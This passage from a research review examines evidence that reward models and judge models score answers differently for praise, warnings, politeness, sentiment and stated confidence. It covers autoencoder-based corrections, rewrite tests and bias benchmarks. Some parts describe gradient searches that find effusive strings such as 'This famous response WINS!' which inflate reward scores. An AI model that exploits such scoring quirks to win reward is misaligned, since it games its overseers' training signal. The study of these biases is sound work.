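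People might rank the altered pairs the same way the reward model does. An assistant that ends a sound answer by calling it dangerous has arguably written a worse answer. The paper defines instability as a change in the reward model's ranking when the human ranking stays the same, but it reports no human ratings of the altered pairs, so we don't know what share of the changes in ranking people would agree with.

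In a second test in the paper, GPT-4o reworded both answers in a pair for up to 15 rounds, targeting the words the score was most sensitive to. This flipped 41.0% of the correctly ranked harmlessness pairs for the Llama-based Skywork model and 37.8% for the Qwen-based one, slightly more than praise and warnings did. Other changes can therefore flip many of these rankings too, at least when they target the most sensitive words. The rewording could also change an answer's tone. In one example, a careful reply about drinking became one that opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to".

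### Detecting and suppressing the effect

The researchers then looked for traces of the added sentences inside the reward models. They averaged the activity at layer 12 over the tokens of each answer and computed the absolute difference between the two answers in a pair. They used a small classifier to distinguish unaltered pairs from altered pairs that had flipped. On the harmlessness pairs, its accuracy was 68.9% with the raw activity and 93.9% with sparse autoencoder features for the Llama-based Skywork model, and 77.5% and 94.9% for the Qwen-based model.

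These results conflict with the evaluations that Peng and colleagues reviewed, in which classifiers on raw activity did at least as well. The averaging may explain part of the difference. An autoencoder feature that is active only on the added sentence still has a clear non-zero average over the whole answer. In the raw activity, every token contributes to every number, so the other tokens can obscure one sentence's effect on the average. A classifier that used raw activity token by token might do much better.

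High accuracy is also less impressive here than it seems, because the altered pairs contained sentences from a list of ten, and a plain text search would have found all of them. On a harder test that used new sentences with different vocabulary, such as "Editor's verdict: this reply falls short of our accuracy bar", accuracy fell to 83.1% with autoencoder features and to 54.9% with raw activity.

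The paper also compares three ways to restore the original rankings. One subtracts the average difference in raw activity between altered and unaltered answers. Another suppresses the 200 autoencoder features whose activity rose most when the researchers altered the answers. The last leaves the reward model alone and adds a correction to its score, computed as a weighted sum of the feature values, with weights learned from examples of flipped pairs. These are the results for praise and warnings on the harmlessness pairs:

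| Reward model and method | Flipped pairs put right | Unaltered pairs still correct | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based Skywork, no change | 0% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Subtracting raw activity | 10.3% | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| Suppressing 200 features | 25.2% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Learned correction | 81.3% | 96.1% | 86.4% |
| Qwen-based Skywork, no change | 0% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Subtracting raw activity | 40.8% | 47.6% | 16.9% |
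| Suppressing 200 features | 60.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Learned correction | 95.2% | 93.9% | 82.6% |

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on six kinds of task, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, so it measures how much an intervention worsens performance elsewhere. The learned correction is effective and does little harm to that performance. However, it reveals little about the cause, because it only has to recognise signs of the added sentences and offset their effect.

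Suppressing features gives better evidence about cause, but in the Qwen-based model it also reduced accuracy on mathematics from 73.2% to 32.2%, while accuracy on safety stayed at about 92%. The suppressed features may also help the model judge mathematics. The drop could also come from the method itself, which replaces the network's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoders were trained only on Anthropic's conversations, so they may reconstruct mathematical text badly.

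A control experiment supports the second explanation. When the researchers suppressed 200 random features in Poisoned-Reward-7B, 83.2% of unaltered pairs remained correct, close to the 82.5% for the selected features. So most of the damage on those pairs did not depend on which features they suppressed. Suppressing the random features corrected 27.0% of flipped pairs, compared with 50.4% for the selected ones. Some of the apparent repair therefore comes from simply disturbing the network, but the selected features also have their own effect.

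The paper doesn't describe those features, so what they respond to is unknown. They could represent praise, warnings, safety vocabulary or the presence of an odd final sentence. The test with new wording narrows this slightly. The correction learned from the original sentences still fixed 68.7% of flipped pairs when the new sentences were about editors and accuracy instead of safety, so it does not depend only on safety vocabulary. But the new sentences are still verdicts on the answer, so the test doesn't show that the features respond to opinion in general.

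### Named features in other reward models

The papers on SARM and SteerRM describe features in reward models, and none of the features they name is labeled as sentiment, opinion or emotion. This is weak evidence that such features are missing, because the papers include only a few examples and the researchers were looking for other things.

SARM is a reward model built so that its score can be read directly from its features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, discarded the later layers, and computed the score as a weighted sum:

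r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

Here z is the value of a feature at the last token of the answer and w is its weight. Training on preference pairs sets the weights. In the version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only 192 of about 65,000 features can be active at once, so every score has at most 192 terms. If a feature with a value of 1,000 has a weight of 0.0004, it adds 0.4 to the score. Doubling the weight would add another 0.4 to that answer's score and wouldn't change the scores of answers without the feature.

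Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety. This raised the scores of safe answers to safety-related prompts and hardly changed the other scores. The same approach could measure or remove a bonus for emotional wording if someone first found a feature for such wording.

The paper describes ten features, with labels based on explanations by GPT-4o. They mostly concern crime, harmful advice, calculation and general help. These four come closest to tone:

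| Label | Weight | Example of text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | "And if you die, don't say I didn't warn you." |
| Guidance and support | +0.00036 | "Let's talk about it when you have some time. Take care!" |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." |
| General advice | +0.00076 | A comparison of two books that ends with "Happy reading!" |

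The feature labels only loosely match the texts that activate them. A polite closing line has no obvious connection with ethics, and another text that activates the "derogatory" feature is calm advice on keeping a low profile. Three of the five features with positive weights have a friendly closing phrase among their printed examples, which resembles the bonus for "No problem!" in the older GPT-J model. But SARM extracts its features at the end of an answer, where closing phrases usually occur, and three examples per feature are too few to show that the phrases themselves raise the score.

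*SAFER* searches for features in a different way. The researchers trained small reward models on about 102,000 pairs chosen for their relevance to safety. For each of 16,384 features, they compared its total activity in chosen answers, h⁺, with its total activity in rejected answers, h⁻:

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rate the highest-ranking features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and kept only the 32 that scored 5. A feature for angry or warm wording could separate chosen from rejected answers very well and still fail this filter, so we can't tell from these 32 whether the reward models have features for tone.

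The formula measures how much more active a feature is in chosen answers than in rejected ones, which may differ from its effect on the score. The top-ranked feature in SAFER responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, yet its value of s is +0.59, so by the formula it is more active in chosen answers. Refusals that name the harm could explain this, or the paper may be missing a minus sign. A feature for criticism could likewise be common in chosen answers without raising their scores.

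### Testing politeness directly

A more direct approach is to choose a property in advance and look for features that respond to it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this mainly for formatting. They generated 500 answers in two versions with the same words, one in plain text and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. They measured how much each autoencoder feature's average activity rose with the formatting, ranked the features by how strong and consistent the rise was across pairs, and took the top ten. When the reward model scores an answer, the method sets those ten features to zero and passes the autoencoder's reconstruction on to the next layer.

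In six Llama-based reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points on pairs in which the wrong answer had the better formatting. It lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when the right answer had the better formatting, as expected if the models had been using formatting as a shortcut. When both answers had the same format, accuracy changed by only about one point.

The features that Sun and colleagues name all respond to formatting, but their automatic descriptions often miss this. One feature responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type, but GPT-4o-mini described it as "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Another responds to marks for emphasis, but its description mentions data structures and programming. Searching feature lists for the word "emotion" could therefore miss a relevant feature or turn up an irrelevant one.

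The paper also mentions SparseRM, a 2025 design that, like SARM, builds a new reward model from sparse features instead of correcting an existing one.

Sun and colleagues ran one test that comes close to measuring the effect of tone. They took 200 pairs of plain-text answers to mathematics and programming problems, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and used GPT-4.1 mini to add small polite phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. A Skywork reward model ranked 65.5% of the original pairs correctly, and 61.0% of the pairs with polite phrases. The researchers then found features for politeness with the same procedure as before and set them to zero, which raised accuracy on the polite pairs to 66.0%.

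The drop is evidence that politeness can raise a score enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. Few people would choose a wrong solution to a mathematics problem because it came with "glad to help", so the human benchmark is fairly clear here. But the effect is small, with correct rankings falling from 131 to 122. The polite versions were also slightly longer, and the test did not compare them with versions that added neutral phrases of the same length.

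The recovery is harder to interpret because Sun and colleagues do not report how the altered reward model ranked the original pairs, without the polite phrases. If its accuracy on those had risen to 70%, for example, the polite phrases would still be lowering it by four points, and the improvement would have had another cause. They don't name the politeness features either, so it is unclear whether these respond to warmth in general or only to a few stock phrases.

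## How do reward models score emotional words?

Sun and colleagues tested a few polite phrases they had chosen in advance. Christian and colleagues instead had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies include pieces of words, computer code and emoji, and contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench in January 2025.

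These are examples from near the top and bottom of two rankings:

| | Gemma-based model, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based model, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | "LOVE" 4.56, "felicity" 4.47, "wonder" 4.09, "bliss" 3.92 | "freedom" 3.36, "LOVE" 3.25, "imagination" 2.84, "opportunity" 2.41 |
| Low scores | "pathologist" −9.25, "killers" −9.31, "ransomware" −9.38, "murderers" −9.50 | Pieces of code, such as ".startswith" −11.00 and ".assertFalse" −11.43 |

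Slurs also score near −9.5 in the Gemma-based model. The model's average score is about −5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so "LOVE" is about seven standard deviations above average, while the lowest words are only about three below. All ten models have this longer tail at the top.

Some form of "love" ranks first in eight of the ten models, and "LIFE" and "freedom" rank first in the other two. This doesn't show that the models reward an emotional tone, because "love" is a sensible answer to a question about the greatest thing, and it names an emotion without expressing one.

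Capital letters are a closer test of tone because they add emphasis without changing the word. All ten models score "LOVE" above "love". The gap is 0.97 in the Llama-based model in the table, which means a 72% preference for the capitals under the Bradley-Terry model, and 0.22 in the Gemma-based one, or 55%. But the Gemma-based model scores "WONDER" slightly below "wonder", so capitals don't always raise the score. Nobody asked people which version they prefer.

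### How far one-word answers are from the training data

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) note in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, that the developer of the two models in the table trained them on the same preference data. That data included about 80,000 pairs that *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes as the training data for the Skywork reward models, three of which are among the ten models. The pairs cover chat, safety, mathematics and code, so a single word is an unusual answer for these models to score.

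The dataset also has a flaw that could affect how reward models score odd tokens. According to *RM-R1* (2025), about 30% of the pairs come from a source in which a stray formatting marker appears in every rejected answer and no chosen one. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to give lower scores to anything that looks like leftover code. That might explain the Llama-based model's lowest-ranked tokens, though the Gemma-based model was trained on the same pairs and ranked violent words lowest instead.

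The scores are not arbitrary, however. The top answers make sense, and the rankings change in a sensible way when the question changes.

### Relevance or a liking for positive words

To measure the effect of sentiment, Christian and colleagues used AFINN-111, a word list with values from −5 for the most negative words to +5 for the most positive. Nielsen (2011), in *A new ANEW*, built the list to detect the strength of sentiment in Twitter posts. For each model, they fitted a straight line to the positive words and another to the negative words:

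score = a + b × sentiment

The slope b is the change in score for each extra point of sentiment. If b were 0.3 for positive words, a word rated +4 would score 0.9 higher than a word rated +1.

Positive words scored higher than negative words overall. In eight of the ten models, scores also rose more steeply with positivity among the positive words than among the negative words. The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant across the models (p < 0.05). Nine models showed the effect when the question was about the "best" thing.

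Christian and colleagues then used a prompt that asked for the worst thing ever. Negative words now scored higher than positive ones, which shows that relevance to the question accounts for much of the first result. On average the slope was steeper among the negative words, but only five of the ten models showed this. The models therefore distinguish more finely between words that suit the question, and do so more consistently when the question is positive. The researchers compare this with a framing effect in people, who pay more attention to an option's good features when asked which they prefer and to its bad features when asked which to reject.

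A simple model shows what the reversed question can separate. Suppose that the score depends on three things: R, the reward for suiting the question; g, a general liking for positive words; and c, a bonus for strong sentiment in either direction. The slopes would then be:

| Question | Slope among positive words | Slope among negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing | R + g + c | R + g − c |
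| Worst thing | −R + g + c | −R + g − c |

If R is larger than g, a positive c makes the slope steeper among positive words for the first question and among negative words for the second. The results show this pattern on average, which is compatible with a bonus for emotional intensity but equally compatible with no bonus. Without a bonus, a reward model would probably still score "bad" and "horrific" similarly as answers to a question about the greatest thing, because both are useless, and score "nice" and "wonderful" differently, because they differ in how well they answer it. A question to which feeling is irrelevant, such as one about the capital of France, would help distinguish the two explanations.

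The general liking, g, is easier to detect. Adding a word's scores for "best" and "worst" cancels R, because a word that suits one question is penalised on the other. If g were zero, "despair" should have about the same total as "love". The paper lists the 20 tokens with the highest totals for each model, and six of the ten lists contain clearly positive words such as "LOVE", "Hope", "Bliss" or "optimism". None of the lists contains a word for violence or suffering, although "war", "death" and "pain" were among the tokens scored. This suggests that many of the models score positive words somewhat higher than their relevance alone would explain. Alternatively, the models may score good answers more reliably on the positive question, perhaps because their training data contain few questions with a grim correct answer.

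Word frequency complicates these comparisons because positive words tend to be more common in English. Christian and colleagues counted the models in which common words scored significantly higher, before and after controlling for sentiment:

| Question | Models, frequency alone | Models, after controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

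They liken this to the "mere-exposure effect", people's tendency to like things they have encountered often, and suspect that it comes from the language models the reward models are built on. For the two positive questions, controlling for sentiment removes much of the effect, so the two influences are hard to separate there. The sentiment slopes come from a regression that leaves out word frequency, so they may include some of its effect. But frequency cannot explain why the preference for positive words reverses when the question asks for the worst thing.

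### Words that avoid an opinion

The highest sums also bear on whether reward models favour opinionated answers. All ten models have "subjective" or "opinion" in their top 20, often with "depends", "disputed" or "impossible". Answering "opinion" when asked for the best or worst thing means that the choice is a matter of opinion, without making that choice. One Skywork model scores "disputed" above "happiness" even when the question is what the greatest thing is.

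On these questions, the models tend to favour responses that avoid a judgement, which is the opposite of the suspected bias. This preference may be reasonable, since the questions have no correct answer and a careful assistant might say so. It also shows why a feature that responds to the word "opinion" does not necessarily reward opinionated text.

Many of the lowest sums belong to profanities, sexual words and ordinary names for groups of people, including "Jews", "Africans" and "homosexual". Christian and colleagues suggest that models learn to penalise these names because they often appear in the unsafe answers that annotators reject. An unpleasant word may likewise score low because of its subject or its association with unsafe text, rather than its negative sentiment.

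### Comparison with human rankings

The study took its human benchmark from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The data cover about 7,500 items and 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

The models' rankings agreed more with each other than with the human ranking. The average Kendall's τ between two models was 0.55, which means they put about 78% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Between a model and the human ranking, it was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs.

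Some of the differences between the human and model rankings fit a bias toward emotion. People ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, while both had an average rank of 320 among the models. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models and "Compassion" in a sixth. According to Christian and colleagues, most of the models' top items concern feelings or inner experience, such as hope and happiness. Two other models had odder top items, "Sports bra" and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

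Of the study's results, this comparison comes closest to showing that reward models overvalue emotion, but it falls well short. Someone who ranks the universe above love may be thinking of size or importance, and the website's users aren't asked which item would make the better answer. They are also shown pictures, and they are volunteers who may not be typical of people in general. The researchers didn't test whether an item's sentiment predicts how much higher the models rank it than people do. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher, so the models do not always penalise terrible things more than people do.

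### Searching for longer answers

Scoring every possible sentence is impossible, so for longer answers the researchers applied Greedy Coordinate Gradient to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model. Other researchers had developed this method to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. It starts with a string of tokens, uses the gradient of the score to propose replacements, and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score.

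For "What is the best thing ever?", one search produced a string that praised "authentic Love" and ended with "Cheers friend!" Another search started from a plain statement that the question is subjective and kept that idea, but added "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss". Emoji were common in the high-scoring strings. For a question about the worst thing ever, a high-scoring string opened with "PHD HERE" and ended with "This famous response WINS!"

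These strings are effusive, and the last one also includes self-praise. They are better evidence about tone than "love" alone, because "Cheers friend!" adds warmth without answering anything. However, the search changes many tokens at once, so we can't tell how much the greeting contributed. It also selects for extremes, and a policy under a KL penalty would be unlikely to write such broken English.

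The searches add a little evidence that reward models generally score positive words higher. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers was 22.0 for the "greatest" question and 17.1 for the "worst" question, so a good answer to the negative question stands out less. The highest-scoring three-token answers found scored 9.4 and 4.6 respectively, but this is a less fair comparison because only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. The searches covered only one model and may have missed higher-scoring answers.

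### What reward models inherit from their base models

The two models in the first table were trained on the same preference pairs, but one ranked "love" first and the other ranked "freedom" first. The 2026 follow-up traces this difference to the language models they were built from. It uses psychologists' lists of words for communion, or relationships with others ("love", "friends"), and agency, or individual goals ("freedom", "success"). The researchers tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative.

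On the positive questions, the Gemma-based models ranked communion words (about love and relationships) higher than the Llama-based models did, and the Llama-based models ranked agency words (about achievement) higher. The differences reversed on the negative questions. They were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

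The same split appears in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to these words before anyone turns them into reward models, and even before developers train them to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right. If a KL penalty with coefficient β had held a policy near a starting model during training, the reward that turned one into the other would be

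r = β · log(q / p) + a constant

where p is the starting model's probability for an answer and q is the trained policy's. They adapted this formula by weighting each token by its average probability under the two models, so that tokens neither would ever write don't dominate. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the end point, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest tokens.

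To see whether preference data remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training, and never closed. On another dataset, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and their gap with Llama persisted even with the most data tested.

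These experiments partly avoid the need for a human benchmark. If two reward models learn from the same choices but score "love" and "freedom" differently, at least one must differ from what people would choose, whatever that is. Some of the reward for a word can therefore come from the base model rather than from annotators. The experiments don't show which model is wrong, or whether the one that scores communal words higher scores them too high.

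Communion words are also not always emotional. They include "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers", whose ranks the Gemma-based model lowered during training. The follow-up's conclusion assumes that RLHF deals effectively with tone, but the experiments measure which values a word names, and tone can vary while the values stay the same. Separating tone from values requires comparing whole answers that have the same content but different tones.

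## Does tone change the score when the content stays the same?

The simplest test on whole answers compares the average scores of emotional and neutral ones, but other differences between the answers can distort the result. Suppose a reward model ignores tone but takes off one point for typos. If 10% of the positive answers and 40% of the negative ones contain typos, the averages will differ by 0.3, and the model will seem to favour positive answers. Conversely, if the positive answers happen to be less accurate, the averages could hide a real bonus for positive wording.

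Rewriting each answer in a different tone avoids this problem if nothing else changes. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, since they need thousands of pairs. But a model told to change only the tone will often fix the spelling and tidy the sentences too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes correcting for these extra edits by rewriting the answer twice.

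### Rewriting twice

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. For an answer y that has some attribute, such as positive sentiment, the method works as follows:

y₁ = y rewritten to remove the attribute
y₂ = y₁ rewritten to put the attribute back
effect = r(y₂) − r(y₁)

If the original answer lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so the effect is r(y₁) − r(y₂). The RATE estimate is the average effect over all the answers, and it doesn't use the original answers' scores.

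Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews got the following scores:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of" | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | "Great to see some of" | No | −5.6 |
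| Second rewrite | "It was great to see some of" | Yes | −5.6 |

GPT-4o, the language model that did the rewriting, also corrected the typos, so comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so comparing them gives the right answer, zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the RATE estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other estimates moved further from zero.

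The correction depends on two assumptions. If b is the true effect of the attribute, and e₁ and e₂ are the changes in score from incidental edits in the two versions, then

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = b + e₂ − e₁

The last two terms cancel on average only if GPT-4o makes the same kinds of incidental edits in both directions and those edits affect the score equally whether or not the attribute is present. The first assumption is doubtful for emotion. A language model may write a longer answer when asked to add enthusiasm and a shorter one when asked to remove it. Length would then still be confounded with tone after two rewrites.

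### What RATE found about sentiment

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three reward models and compared the results with simple differences between average scores. The simple method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, but smaller effects for sentiment. So on these datasets, other differences between positive and negative answers hid part of the effect of sentiment.

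However, the rewrites often changed more than tone. The paper prints ten examples from Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, with scores from a reward model called ArmoRM. These five show how much the edits varied:

| Wording of the positive and negative versions | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A degree "prepares you" / is "unable to" | 0.109 | 0.039 | +0.070 |
| A "wonderful" / "disappointing" example of a soup | 0.102 | 0.051 | +0.052 |
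| Vegetables as "exciting options" / "unpopular choices" | 0.107 | 0.090 | +0.018 |
| "It's great" / "It's frustrating" to try relaxation techniques | 0.100 | 0.092 | +0.008 |
| "Enjoying" / "suffering from" one cigarette a day | 0.049 | 0.052 | −0.003 |

Two of the ten examples change more than tone, since the edit about the degree reverses a fact and the one about the soup reverses a verdict. The average difference across all ten is 0.020, and these two account for about 61% of the total. The relaxation example is closer to a pure change of tone, and its difference is much smaller.

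Film reviews have the same problem, because a review's sentiment is its main message. One review in the paper praises a film's acting but calls its story a jumble of subplots. The original scored 0.113, its negative rewrite scored 0.090, and its second positive rewrite scored 0.113. In that positive rewrite, the jumble is "a rich tapestry" and the limited recommendation is a strong one, so the gap of 0.023 between the rewrites reflects a different opinion of the film as well as more cheerful wording.

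RATE's sentiment test also compares positive with negative text, whereas reward models are suspected of favouring emotional text over neutral text. Four of the ten printed examples allow a rough check of that suspicion, because their originals are plain statements that the dataset labels as negative. The average scores are 0.0838 for the plain originals, 0.0837 for the positive rewrites and 0.0795 for the negative ones. In these four examples, positive wording scored no higher than plain wording, and negative wording scored slightly lower. This is weak evidence, because it comes from four texts scored by one reward model, and the comparison with the originals lacks RATE's correction. But it suggests that a sentiment effect can come from a penalty for negative wording without any bonus for positive wording.

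Some answers have no sentiment to reverse. Reber and colleagues describe one that asks whether the user wants folded clothes to be the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, it asked whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A low score for that sentence would show only that the reward model penalises odd English.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that tests each suspected cause in both directions. It starts with two answers that a reward model scores differently and has a language model propose behaviours that might explain the gap. It then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Requiring both results gives some protection against the effects of incidental edits. If the rewriter also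 polishes the text and this always raises scores, the polishing helps a false explanation pass the first test but causes that explanation to fail the second.

Explanations proposed by GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. He and colleagues then trained smaller language models on the test results, which raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. So if the warmer of two answers scores higher, warmth is a plausible explanation for the gap, but explanations like this are often wrong.

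### Rewrites compared with human judgements

RATE measures how much a property changes the score, but not how much people think it should. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with people on pairs built by double rewriting. They amplified five properties: length, structure (such as numbered lists), technical jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgments were compared with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork preference pairs.

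They then tried to correct the reward models by retraining them. They took existing preference pairs in which neither answer had a given property, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label unchanged. These are the rates of disagreement with the human majority:

| Property | Disagreement before retraining | Change after retraining, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
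|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Over 50% | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | Over 50% | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | Under 44% | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 40.6% | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | 12.6% | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The limit for length follows from the overall average of 39.4%. Retraining lowered that average to 32.5%, but only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the retraining did little harm elsewhere.

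The reward models overvalued jargon compared with people. They scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it only 20.9% of the time. Without the human benchmark, the 47.5% rate would look like indifference to jargon. A reward model could overvalue emotional wording in the same way while still scoring the plain version higher for most answers.

Jargon also shows how ordinary preference data can mislead a reward model. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. Those answers were probably better in other ways, such as being closer to what an expert would write. When the rewrites changed only the jargon, most people disliked it.

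None of the five properties is emotion. Sycophancy comes closest, but GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language rather than express feeling. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time and the reward models chose it slightly less often, so the reward models did not overvalue sycophancy on average in this test. But they were poor at predicting which sycophantic answers people would like. They disagreed with people 40.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

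The retraining method would also be risky for tone. The rejected answer in each new pair always has the targeted property, so the reward model learns to penalise that property even where people like it. Before retraining, the reward models preferred structured answers about as often as people did. Their disagreement with people rose afterwards, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. If the same method were applied to warmth, it could teach a reward model to penalise condolences.

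### Weak correlations in the preference data

If people strongly preferred positive or polite answers, that preference should be visible in the data that reward models learn from. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked for it in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. The correlation with being chosen was about 0.017 for sentiment and −0.007 for polite phrases. If half the answers were positive and half negative, a correlation of 0.017 would mean that people chose 50.9% of the positive answers and 49.2% of the negative ones.

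A finer analysis of tone gave a similar result. Most chosen and rejected texts had a neutral or positive tone. Joy and love were slightly more common in the chosen texts, and anger in the rejected ones.

This is evidence against a large bonus for sentiment in the labels, but it may understate a small one. Each entry in this dataset contains the whole conversation, and the two entries in a pair usually differ only in the final reply. Oprea and Bâra report average lengths of 956 and 940 characters, which suggests that they measured whole conversations. If they also measured sentiment on whole conversations, most of the text they scored was identical within each pair, which would pull the correlation towards zero.

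These are also simple correlations, which in RATE showed smaller sentiment effects than rewriting did. Oprea and Bâra warn that a property with a weak effect on its own can matter in combination with others. In their clearest example, toxicity levels were similar in chosen and rejected texts, but adding a toxicity score to one reward model's input raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 72% to 78%.

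A weak preference in the labels also doesn't guarantee a weak effect on the score. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, the five properties correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Reward models can therefore reward a property that people mildly dislike, though nobody has shown this for sentiment.

### Emotional wording and judge models

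Developers also use general language models as judges. A judge model takes written instructions and two answers and picks the better answer. Developers can use these choices as rewards in training, so a bias for or against emotion would have similar consequences.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six judge models for 12 possible biases. To test for sentiment bias, they used 500 questions from mathematics and science datasets. They had GPT-4o rewrite one of the two answers to each question in an emotional tone while trying to preserve its meaning, then checked whether the judge's verdict changed. In their example, the emotional answer says the result of a sum "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality".

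Emotional wording may lower an answer's chances in such a test. Sad wording is out of place in an arithmetic solution, and a human judge might mark it down too. Factual questions can reveal an unreasonable bonus for emotion, but not how a judge treats a warm reply to someone in distress. The main measure, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stay the same. It falls by the same amount whether the judge switches to the emotional answer or away from it, so a low rate alone doesn't show which tone the judge prefers.

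The more recent *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes reward models in the same kind of test, comparing seven of them with 11 judge models that write out their verdicts. For each bias, the researchers altered 500 human-labelled preference pairs, for example by adding emotional wording. Another language model then removed the pairs in which the alteration had changed which answer was really better. The researchers measured bias only on pairs that the model being tested had ranked correctly before the alteration, so that ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as bias. They found significant biases in both kinds of model, though the patterns varied.

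The paper's example of sentiment bias pairs the correct answer "Regrettably, 0.9 is greater than 0.11" with a wrong answer that describes its claim as "wonderful and exciting". A model that chose the wrong answer might be rewarding delight or penalising regret. If only the wrong answer were emotional, the test would miss a bias against emotion, because a model with that bias would still rank the pair correctly.

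*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which compares seven biases of judge models on nine benchmarks, also reports inconsistent results for sentiment. Sentiment bias has the smallest average of the seven in one of the study's two sets of figures and the second largest in the other. The work on judges therefore gives no good reason to expect emotional text to score higher in general, and it may point to a penalty on factual questions.

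### Stated confidence

Opinion, emotion and confidence need separate tests. Zhou and colleagues illustrate a bias towards assertive answers with "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9", which is confident and wrong but neither emotional nor opinionated.

In their 2024 paper *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues attached high or low confidence ratings to answers and had reward models score the answers. The reward models tended to favour answers with high ratings, whether or not the answers were good.

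This result shows overvaluing more clearly than most of the evidence on tone because interpreting it requires little data on human preferences. A high rating is useful on a correct answer and harmful on a wrong one, so a reward model that gives higher scores for high ratings in both cases must be overvaluing them on wrong answers. The result is also consistent with the older GPT-J reward model's penalty for "I don't know". But answers rarely include a numerical rating, and a reward model might score an assertive style differently.

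Leng and colleagues also proposed retraining reward models to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. This avoids the main weakness of the retraining by Bharadwaj and colleagues, because the reward model learns when confidence is appropriate instead of learning to penalise it everywhere. A similar method for warmth would need some pairs in which people preferred the warm version and others in which they preferred the plain one.

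### Whose opinions reward models favour

Other studies measure which opinions get higher scores. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024) used reward models to score more than 13,000 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, with each pair on the same topic. Existing open-source reward models tended to score the left-leaning statements higher, and the larger models did so more strongly. Reward models that the researchers trained only to prefer true statements to false ones also tended to score the left-leaning statements higher.

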